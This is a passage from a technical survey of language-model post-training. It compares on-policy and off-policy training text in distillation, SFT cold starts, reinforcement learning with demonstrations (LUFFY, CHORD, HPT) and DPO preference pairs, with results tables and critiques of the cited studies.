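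*How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) tests the effect of inserted teacher text on questions that the student failed. The teacher writes a paragraph at the point where the answer went wrong, and the student continues from there. The paragraph repaired answers, but in the main study it made no difference to training, either as context for the student's continuation or as a target. In a pilot, training on the continuations improved the student by 3.1 points, less than training on the student's own second attempts from the same point. Adding a loss on the teacher's paragraph raised the gain to 7.9 points, which suggested that the student should learn to write the correction itself, but a planned replication found no benefit from that loss.

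The context result is consistent with exposure bias, since a student that always continues after a teacher's correction trains in a situation it won't meet when it generates text alone. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) avoids this by having the student write an opening and the teacher continue it for a limited number of tokens. The student trains only on the teacher's part. The method doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, and it trains the student to follow up a correction as well as begin one. But if the opening can't be repaired, the student learns to continue a failed attempt.

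Another drawback of the rules in this family is that they set the distribution of the resulting text only indirectly, through thresholds and takeover lengths. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) makes this criticism and instead samples every token from a specified blend of the two models' probabilities.

### Whole answers from both models

Mixing complete answers is much easier to program, because each model writes without interruption. *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (Calderon, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small T5 and BART students on four tasks with short outputs. In its method, Joint-Teaching, the student writes the text for a random half of the training steps and the teacher writes it for the other half. In both cases, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The table shows how much of the gap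 between an ordinarily fine-tuned student and its teacher each method closed.

| Who wrote the training text | Summaries | Questions about a text | Explanations of events | Shakespeare in modern English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 73.0% | 58.4% | 48.2% | 81.7% |
| The student | 68.7% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 79.4% |
| Each for half the steps | 80.8% | 66.7% | 48.2% | 87.7% |

Joint-Teaching did best in 25 of 32 comparisons, and Calderon and colleagues put its average advantage over teacher text at 5.7% of the gap. But GKD's experiments favoured student text alone for translation and mathematics. The results probably differ because teacher text is worth keeping in the mixture when it still contains something new to the student. GKD's fixed data were examples its students had already trained on, while Calderon and colleagues had the teacher sample several answers per input and also answer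 many inputs that had no human answer.

### Who wrote the history and who writes the action

At each step, an agent writes some reasoning and an operation, such as a search, then reads the result before starting the next step. Its prefix therefore has two parts, the history of earlier steps and the beginning of the current action, and they can have different authors. For example, the student might handle the first five steps badly and the teacher might write the sixth.

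*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) compares all four combinations. The teacher is a frozen copy of the initial student that also receives written guidance on strategies and common failures for each kind of task. The experiments used three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and the 14B Ministral-3) and four environments: answering questions with data tools (ToolQA), office work (OfficeBench), household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Training ran for eight rounds, with new student text after each. In every combination, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the current action, using forward KL.

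The table shows success rates for Qwen3-14B.

| History | Action | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 19.8% | 7.8% | 42.3% | 9.1% |
| Teacher | Teacher | 84.9% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| Student | Teacher | 85.2% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| Teacher | Student | 84.3% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Student | Student | 79.1% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 67.9% |

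Training on student histories with teacher actions gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 settings. In the other two, both on ToolQA, text written entirely by the teacher led by 0.6 points. Text written entirely by the student gave the lowest success rate in all 12. Switching the loss to reverse KL changed success rates by less than a point, so an unsuitable loss doesn't explain why the student's own text did worst.

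Teacher actions were better than student actions by 3.6 to 14.4 points after a student's history, but by at most 1.9 points after a teacher's history. To find out why, Gao and colleagues had a large language model label samples of the training text. Between 83% and 85% of student histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with 14% to 19% of teacher histories. Student histories therefore give the teacher far more to correct, but it does so less reliably when it has to complete an action the student started. On student histories with an uncorrected error, Qwen3-8B's teacher chose an appropriate action 80% of the time when it wrote the whole action, 71% when the student had written the reasoning, and 56% when the student had also written half the operation.

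Gao and colleagues restarted four distilled versions of Qwen3-14B from the same histories containing errors. The version trained on student histories and teacher actions corrected the error and finished the task most often. The versions trained on teacher histories did better than the fully on-policy version on fresh tasks, but were no better at recovering from errors.

This is close to DAgger, in which the expert supplies actions for states the learner reached. The teacher writes a complete action, whereas in ordinary OPD it only scores the student's tokens. This takes more compute, because the teacher must generate text after every student history in every round.

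### Equal shares, different pairings

Gao and colleagues then trained on mixtures of the four combinations. In each mixture below, the student wrote half the histories and half the actions.

| Mixture | Teacher history, teacher action | Student history, teacher action | Teacher history, student action | Student history, student action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same author for both | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
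| Different authors | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Even | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Mostly different authors | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

With Qwen3-14B, the even mixture beat the first two in all four environments and beat the best single combination by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The last mixture beat the even one in all 12 settings, but by only 0.1 to 1.9 points. A single number such as the student share is therefore not enough to describe an agent's training data.

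Fully student-written text was worth including, even though it gave the worst results on its own. When Gao and colleagues replaced that quarter of the even mixture with more fully teacher-written text, success rates fell. They argue that the combinations teach different strengths, partly because training on fully student-written text leads to fewer repeated failures and planning mistakes. But their published counts show the most of both for that combination in all three models. The claim matches the counts for the student-history, teacher-action combination, so the paper may have mislabelled it. A simpler explanation, that models generalise better from more varied training data, would also fit the results.

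The small differences are uncertain because Gao and colleagues trained only one student per combination and repeated only the evaluation, three times. Their error estimates therefore leave out variation between training runs. The 11-point gap on WebShop is too large for that variation to explain, but it could account for a half-point gain unless the gain recurs across settings, as the last mixture's did. The teacher's advantage also came entirely from written guidance, and a larger teacher that behaves differently from the student might be worse at continuing student histories.

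### When a cold start helps

The remaining way to mix teacher and student text is to use one before the other, usually starting with SFT on teacher text (a cold start) and then training on-policy.

Li and colleagues used SFT on teacher text before OPD to improve a weak run. A 4B Qwen3 chat model wrote 200,000 answers to mathematics questions, and the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on them before continuing with OPD on about 30,000 other prompts. A second student went straight to OPD on the same prompts. It began with a much lower overlap ratio, went through an unstable period and never caught up in accuracy. The two stages together therefore worked better than OPD alone, but the first student also had 200,000 more examples to learn from, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from preparing it for OPD. The Assamese result is clearer on that point. The Gemma student scored about 73 after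 training on people's translations, with or without SFT first, while doing SFT first raised its score after on-policy training from 36.1 to 74.6.

SFT on the teacher's answers before OPD can also do harm. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 0.5B expert taught larger students from its own family. When the students first had an epoch of SFT on the expert's answers to 20,000 prompts, their best scores during OPD were 6.6 points lower for the 3B student, 15.7 for the 7B student and 19.4 for the 14B student. The SFT had pulled every student down to roughly the expert's level, a drop of 32 points for the 14B student before OPD began. Teachers this much weaker than their students are unusual, but SFT generally copies a teacher's weaknesses along with its strengths, and OPD with the same teacher provides little training signal to undo them.

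The initial SFT may not be worthwhile even with a stronger teacher. As described earlier, when Zhao and colleagues tried it before Semi-OPD on two instruction-tuned students, it lowered their final accuracy. They also started ordinary OPD from a checkpoint distilled on the teacher's rollouts. In pairs with low overlap, accuracy drifted to the level that OPD reaches from scratch, as it did after Semi-OPD. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found a lasting benefit. But the SFT raised the overlap in Zhao and colleagues' two pairs only from 62.5% to 62.9% and 63.1%, and their students could already write usable answers, whereas a base model has more to gain.

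SFT can also hurt when there are too few examples. With only 100 GSM8K problems, Xu and colleagues found that SFT raised the on-policy student's accuracy from 12.1% to 16.1% but lowered speculative distillation's from 18.8% to 16.7%. They attribute the drop to overfitting.

*SPEAR* (2026) varies the length of the SFT cold start before a form of distillation based on reinforcement learning. With a 4B Qwen3 student on MATH, using 30% of the data for SFT gave the best result. *SPEAR* suggests that results declined beyond that point because more SFT made the student's later attempts too uniform. But the total amount of data was fixed, so each extra SFT example also left one fewer for the second stage, and that alone could explain the decline.

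A developer can detect the worst case with little effort by testing the student right after SFT. If it scores lower than it did before SFT, the cold start has removed some ability that OPD may not restore.

### Changing the mixture during training

A cold start abruptly changes the source of the training text. Xu and colleagues tried a similar switch within distillation, using human-written text for the first half of training and the student's own text for the second. This often worked worse than using either source throughout. They attribute this to the sudden change in the data, and point out that speculative distillation makes the transition gradually, as the teacher rejects fewer of the student's tokens.

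Gao and colleagues got better results by varying the proportions during training while keeping every source in use. Starting from the even mixture, they moved 80% of the fully teacher-written text into the first four of the eight rounds. By round four, the student was 8.7 to 13.2 points ahead of one trained on a constant mixture, but its final lead was only 0.7 to 2.0 points. Moving 80% of the fully student-written text into the last four rounds slowed early progress in two of the three environments but improved the final score by 2.0 to 2.9 points. Doing both gave the best final score in all three. These scores come from validation sets of 107 to 200 tasks, so 2 points is a difference of two to four tasks. The early lead is therefore well supported, and is useful to anyone who has to stop training early, but the final gains are tentative.

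*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) shows that the opposite order, from newer text to older, can help. As a student changes, it becomes less likely to write its early prefixes, but it still disagrees with the teacher on them. The method, R-OPD, therefore trains on fresh rollouts first and then brings back rollouts from the initial student, using the gradients to decide when. Over eight mathematics tests with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, it beat continued fresh sampling by 4.4 points for a 0.6B student and 6.2 points for a 1.7B student. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the gains were about half as large. Replaying recent rollouts did not produce the same improvement, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gains. It is less clear why training on prefixes that the student now seldom writes should help. The initial rollouts may be shorter and cleaner than the later ones, as they were in the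 Semi-OPD experiments, in which case R-OPD works partly because it ends on better text.

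## Adding demonstrations to reinforcement learning and preference training

Unlike distillation, RLVR gives the model a single reward for each answer, and sometimes that reward provides no feedback. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups.

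Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with Llama 3.1 8B in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. Reinforcement learning worked when the model trained on 7,300 problems that DeepSeek-R1 could solve within 2,000 tokens. When it trained on a harder set of 25,400 problems, with solutions of up to 4,000 tokens, the training reward collapsed to zero.

A demonstration (a correct solution by a person or another model) provides the success missing from the model's own attempts, but it can also disrupt what the model already does well. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's solutions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell during the first few epochs, rose above the starting level, and then slipped again. After one epoch, its average answer to a mathematics problem had grown from 659 tokens to 9,966, compared with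 6,132 for R1's own solutions. Its AIME 2024 score had dropped from 11.7% to 8.5%.

### LUFFY puts a demonstration into the group

LUFFY, a method by Yan and colleagues, treats the demonstration as one more sampled answer. The student writes seven answers to each problem, and a stored solution from R1 is the eighth. If the student fails all seven times, the average reward is 1/8, so the demonstration has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer has −0.125. The demonstration loses influence as the student improves. If the student solves the problem six times out of seven, the demonstration's advantage falls to 0.125, the same as for each of the student's right answers.

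As with stale rollouts, each token of the demonstration needs an importance weight, here the student's probability for the token, *p*, divided by the teacher's. R1 divides text into different tokens, which makes its probabilities awkward to use, so Yan and colleagues set them all to 1. With $\hat A$ as the advantage, the update for each token is then

$$\hat A \cdot p \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p$$

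SFT has a weight of 1 where this formula has *p*. A token to which the student assigns a probability of 1% therefore gets a hundredth of the weight it would get in SFT, and training mostly reinforces what the student would have written anyway. Yan and colleagues found that the student's entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Their remedy, policy shaping, replaces *p* with *p*/(*p* + γ) in the objective, with γ = 0.1. This changes the update's weight from *p* to γ*p*/(*p* + γ)². For a token with a probability of 0.01, the weight rises from 0.01 to 0.083, and for one with a probability of 0.9, it falls from 0.9 to 0.09. They also removed GRPO's clipping, which ignores some updates when a token's probability has moved too far since sampling.

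The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| | Student's answers only | With a demonstration in the group |
|---|---|---|
| No further changes | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Policy shaping | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| No clipping | 44.9 | – |
| Policy shaping and no clipping | – | 50.1 |

Adding a demonstration helped only when unlikely tokens in the demonstration had more weight, and the same changes did not help without a demonstration. The paper's significance test resamples the test questions but not the training runs, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

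LUFFY also outscored SFT on the same solutions (44.1) and SFT followed by reinforcement learning (48.2), and it used 59% as many GPU-hours as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The paper's headline gain of 6.4 points is over the best earlier RLVR model. The gain over the researchers' own reinforcement learning run on the same problems is 4.6 points. LUFFY's training reward rose steadily on the hard problems where Llama's reward had collapsed.

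### CHORD weights a separate SFT term

LUFFY needs a demonstration for every problem. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the demonstrations in a loss of their own:

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 other problems. Their method, CHORD, has two versions. CHORD-μ lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 updates, which gradually shifts training from SFT to reinforcement learning. CHORD-φ keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies the SFT loss on each token by *p*(1 − *p*). This weight is largest when *p* is 0.5, so training focuses on tokens the student is unsure about. They chose this shape because entropy jumped when demonstrations had full weight and collapsed when they used importance weights.

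The table compares the weights that the methods give to a demonstration token, before multiplying by the advantage or by μ.

| Student's probability for the token | SFT | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

LUFFY gives very unlikely tokens about eight times the weight that CHORD-φ does. Zhang and colleagues argue that this weighting can still disrupt a model whose style is far from the demonstrator's. They trained instruction-tuned models, which already had an established style, whereas LUFFY's main experiment started from a base model. In the table below, the mathematics scores are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the tool-use scores are for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. AMC is another American mathematics competition.

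| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 46.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 77.1 |
| Best SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 76.1 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 78.5 |

The two versions scored about the same on mathematics, but CHORD-μ's answers averaged 6,081 tokens, almost exactly the length of R1's, while CHORD-φ's averaged 2,444. A developer who wants to keep a model's concise style therefore has a reason to prefer CHORD-φ.

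Without token weights, the schedule for μ matters. With μ fixed at 0.1 or 0.5, the student earned less reward than with a falling μ, and with μ fixed at 0.02 it did little better than with reinforcement learning alone. The form of the token weight matters less, as long as it doesn't give unlikely tokens too much weight. Training only on the 5% of demonstration tokens where the student's entropy was highest gave 17.2 on AIME 2024 in a shorter run, compared with 14.0 for CHORD-φ, but slightly worse results on the other tests. Focal loss, whose weight grows as *p* shrinks, gave 34.4 on AMC, far below the 55.0 of reinforcement learning alone. LUFFY's shaping also raises the weight of unlikely tokens, but only to a small fraction of what SFT gives them, which may be why it didn't cause the same collapse.

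Zhang and colleagues also tried lowering μ as the average reward rose. On tool use, the model scored 78.1 when the SFT term reached zero at an average reward of 0.5, and 75.6 when it reached zero at 0.7.

### HPT switches according to success

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, make a similar decision separately for each problem. In their method, HPT (Hybrid Post-Training), the student writes eight answers, and *P* is the share that are right. Then

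$$L = \begin{cases} L_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } P \le \gamma \\ L_{\text{RL}} & \text{if } P > \gamma \end{cases}$$

Here γ is a success threshold, unrelated to LUFFY's γ. With the threshold at 0, the student learns from the demonstration only when all eight of its answers are wrong, which is when GRPO provides no learning signal. SFT therefore dominates at first and later shrinks to a small share of training. The weaker of two Qwen students relied on SFT for longer.

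Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.9 on the same six tests with a threshold of 0. Raising the threshold to 1/8 or 2/8, which means more SFT, lowered the average to 38.7 and 39.0, respectively. Lv and colleagues chose 2/8 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker at mathematics.

They also tested three ways to use the demonstration after the student fails: as an SFT target, as an answer in LUFFY's off-policy reinforcement learning, or as both, with a weight of 0.1 on the SFT loss and 1 on the off-policy loss. In all three cases, the student also learned from its own answers by on-policy reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be for the 1.5B model, since the SFT row matches that model's main results.

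| Use of the demonstration | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16.6 | 51.0 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 41.9 |
| SFT and off-policy reinforcement learning | 16.7 | 46.9 | 79.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| Off-policy reinforcement learning | 16.6 | 47.3 | 76.2 | 41.6 | 38.1 |

The demonstrations came from the same source in each row, so the differences are due to the update. One plausible reason is that a student model that has failed eight times has the most to learn from tokens to which it assigns low probability, and off-policy reinforcement learning gives those tokens the least weight relative to SFT.

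This result seems to conflict with CHORD's, where demonstrations at full weight did harm. But HPT uses full weight only on problems the student can't yet solve, and its students were base models. Zhang and colleagues found that a base model's reward rose steadily under a constant mixture of SFT and reinforcement learning, but the same mixture made an instruction-tuned model unstable. Plain SFT on failed problems is therefore a reasonable choice for a base model, while an instruction-tuned model may need CHORD's token weights.

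With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HPT averaged 52.7, compared with 49.8 for LUFFY and 46.5 for SFT followed by GRPO. With the 1.5B model, Lv and colleagues report 41.9 for HPT and 34.7 for LUFFY, but Yan and colleagues had reported 38.0 for LUFFY with the same model and tests. With that score, HPT's lead would be 3.9 points instead of 7.2.

The student can also continue from the opening of a demonstration, which makes a correct answer more likely on a hard problem. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does this with openings very unlike the student's own text. Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier methods of this kind. UFT removes more and more of the demonstration during training, and BREAD has the student branch off from the demonstration's intermediate steps. The student's continuation is on-policy, but it may start from an opening that the student would rarely write on its own.

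### Bugs in the SFT baseline

A simpler alternative to these methods is to run SFT on the demonstrations and then ordinary reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that many published comparisons used a version of this procedure that was faulty because of two bugs. One was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When DeepSpeed kept the optimiser on the CPU, it silently dropped some of the small batches whose gradients should be summed for each update. The other was in the training program OpenRLHF, which weighted the losses of different batches incorrectly.

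With both bugs fixed, SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat the mixed methods on mathematics. It still beat them with 50 reinforcement learning updates instead of 500, while using fewer arithmetic operations than they did. The paper's explanation is that a student already trained with SFT finds rewarded answers from the start of reinforcement learning, while a student in a mixed method has to learn the new behaviour and refine it at the same time.

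This undermines the claim that LUFFY's 1.9-point lead over the two-stage procedure is due to mixing. The paper notes that many later methods followed Yan and colleagues' SFT set-up. HPT's 6.2-point lead is also doubtful, since its SFT baseline scored 44.5 with the 7B model, almost the same as LUFFY's 44.1. For CHORD, Zhang and colleagues ran SFT with LLaMA-Factory, so the OpenRLHF bug did not affect their results, but the DeepSpeed bug may still have. Experiments that vary a token weight or a threshold within one method are less affected, because they don't depend on the SFT baseline.

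The two-stage procedure is therefore the one to try first in mathematics when demonstrations are plentiful. The number of demonstrations may also matter more than how the developer mixes them in. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 5,000 to 20,000, the AIME score with SFT alone rose from about 15% to 24%, a larger gain than CHORD's lead over the two-stage procedure. Adding reinforcement learning with their combined approach raised the score to 33%.

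### Demonstrations from a stronger model

In the main experiments on LUFFY and CHORD, the demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model than any of the students. Students trained only by reinforcement learning were not trained on R1's reasoning. When a student trained with LUFFY or CHORD outperforms them, the gain could come from learning off-policy or from having access to R1, and the experiments can't separate the two.

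Zhang and colleagues ran a partial check on tool use with demonstrations from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is weaker than R1 but closer in style to the student. CHORD-φ scored 78.3 with these demonstrations and 78.5 with R1's. SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored higher with the weaker demonstrator, 77.7 compared with 76.1. The best available model is therefore not always the best source of demonstrations, just as it is not always the best teacher for SFT. But the 72B demonstrator is still much larger than the 3B student, so the comparison doesn't remove the confound.

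A cleaner test would use the student's own rare successes as demonstrations. If the student solves a problem 1% of the time, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Storing that answer and adding it to later groups would supply the missing reward without a stronger model. Keeping most of the gain would mean that the student had lacked the reward, while losing the gain would mean that it had needed R1's reasoning.

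The comparisons also leave out on-policy distillation, which beat reinforcement learning in the Qwen3 experiments described earlier. But LUFFY, CHORD and HPT have the advantage of needing only the teacher's text.

### Who wrote the preference pairs

Preference training has a different way of using text from other models, because it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. For a prompt *x* with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

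$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Suppose the student often writes "3 × 14 = 52". Training on a pair of its own answers, one with 42 and one with 52, makes that mistake less likely. In a pair from other models, the wrong answer might be 48, which the student would hardly ever write, so making it less likely changes little. But other models' answers may include good ones that the student would not produce. If all of the student's answers to a prompt are poor, the best of them still becomes the preferred answer in training.

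Earlier studies disagreed about whether on-policy or off-policy data is better. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that on-policy data did better, but Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, point out that that study's controlled setting differed from real language model alignment. Tang and colleagues, in the study described earlier, also found that on-policy data did better, although the gap was smallest on general chat. Other researchers found little or no gain from on-policy data. Li and Khashabi note that some of these comparisons changed the training algorithm as well as the data.

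They therefore used DPO throughout and changed only the source of the answers. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 prompts with answers by models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4. For the other pairs, the starting model answered the same prompts, and a scoring model picked the best and worst answers. Li and Khashabi call these pairs on-policy, but in this report's terms they are semi-on-policy, because the model does not write new answers as it trains.

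The table shows how pairs from the starting model changed the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with off-policy pairs. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge model picks the student's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for answer length.

| Type of prompt | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 |
| Mathematics | +5.7 |
| Creative writing | −2.9 |
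| Personal recommendations | −3.3 |

Answer length did not explain the pattern. The evidence is stronger for the advantage in coding and mathematics than for the losses on open-ended prompts, because those losses are small and each category covers only part of the test.

SimpleMix takes half of the pairs from each source. The next table gives win rates across all prompt types. Tulu 3 here is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that has had only SFT, and HelpSteer2 is another preference dataset.

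| Model and dataset | Before DPO | Off-policy pairs | Starting model's pairs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The mixture did best in every row, even though the number of pairs was the same. The average gain of 6.03 points given in the abstract matches only the Tulu results. The average gain for Llama Instruct is about 3 points. Equal shares also did better than the other proportions Li and Khashabi tried.

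The quality of the mixed answers is a more likely reason for the benefit than their variety. The scoring model gave them an average of −3.4, compared with −9.4 for the starting model's own answers at temperature 1. When Li and Khashabi tried four ways of selecting a subset of the off-policy pairs, choosing the highest-scoring answers nearly always beat choosing those the student was most likely to write. As with LUFFY, some of the benefit of outside text may come from better models having written it, since UltraFeedback includes answers by GPT-4. Variety alone did not help. When the starting model wrote all the answers, raising its sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%, and asking it for deliberately different answers lowered it to 21.4%.

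The best source may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* argues that off-policy pairs are sometimes more effective, and that on-policy pairs are worth their extra computation once a model reaches what the paper calls the preference fine-tuning stage. Li and Khashabi's averages neither support nor contradict this, because the two sources differ by less than a point in every row of the table.

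Collecting fresh pairs throughout training requires a person or a scoring model to keep judging new answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less expensive compromise, in which the developer generates one batch of the model's own pairs before DPO starts or resumes and adds it to an existing off-policy dataset. SimpleMix works this way, so its gains don't require new samples at every update.

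## Judging the result by accuracy, generalisation and forgetting

Most of the scores so far are for problems like the ones the student trained on. Supporters of on-policy data also claim that it helps a model generalise to changed or harder tasks and forget less of what it could already do. The best-known evidence for both claims compares SFT with reinforcement learning, which differ in more than the source of the training text.

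### A card game with new rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11B Llama vision model on two tasks and then tested it on changed versions of them. In a card game, the model had to combine four playing cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. In a navigation task, the model chose compass directions in training and relative ones, such as "left", in the test. Other tests changed only the images, with red cards instead of black ones, or other cities instead of New York.

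Reinforcement learning and further SFT started from the same SFT checkpoint and used equal amounts of estimated compute, including the compute for sampling answers.

| Change at test time | Shared starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
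| Navigation in text, relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation in images, relative directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game in images, red cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation in images, other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The last row covers only 18 routes, so the drop after SFT is one route, while the gain from reinforcement learning is 11. The two rows on relative directions score individual steps. Choosing randomly among the six available actions would be right about 17% of the time, so a score of 1.3% suggests that the model was still answering with compass directions, and so may have known where to go but used the wrong words.

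The two methods differed in more than who wrote the text. Each SFT example contained one perfect answer, while in reinforcement learning the model had up to five attempts at each hand of cards, with feedback from a checking program after each one. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts in the text version, the gain on the new card values was 0.48 points with one attempt and 5.99 with ten. On-policy text therefore helped very little here when the model had only one attempt. Some of the larger gain with ten may come from the extra tries, because a correct equation on any attempt counted as success.

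Accuracy on the new card values still fell when Chu and colleagues ran SFT on examples that included mistakes and the checker's comments, so the lack of feedback doesn't explain why SFT made the model worse. A simpler explanation is that the training data never varied the rule, so a model could answer every training example correctly while ignoring that part of the prompt. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* also focuses on the data, and proposes filtering SFT examples to narrow the gap.

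### Forgetting after SFT and after reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and benchmark scores that SFT and GRPO could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, the benchmark scores hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. SFT on 7B and 14B models showed the same trade-off in chemistry.

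The sweep over settings makes this stronger evidence than a comparison at one learning rate. But the SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, while the GRPO models learned from their own answers and a reward.

A follow-up on the chemistry task comes closer to isolating the effect of the training text. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, resampled as the model changed, which is effectively SFT on on-policy data. The model forgot roughly as little as it did with GRPO. SimPO, a preference method trained here on other models' right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT, so the protection of old abilities did not come from learning from wrong answers.

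Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by arguing that a task usually has many perfect solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to end at one close to the original model. Suppose the model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.6. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25. The KL of this new policy from the original model, averaged over the new policy's answers, is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, which is the smallest of any policy that is always right. A demonstrator who always writes the second answer is also always right, but copying that demonstrator gives a KL of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect policy, but their proof relies on assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet.

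They tested the idea with a small network that had to name any even digit when shown an even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. The KL between the original and trained networks on this task predicted how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothes, with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 for the language models. The small network forgot even less after SFT on labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to its starting point than it did after reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as that network. In this toy task, off-policy labels did no extra harm if they were close to what the network would already have produced.

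*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with other models and tasks. The SFT answers came from a 70B Llama model. The target tasks were IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). In the table, "gain" is the improvement on the target task in percentage points, and "drop" is the average loss on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests.

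| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

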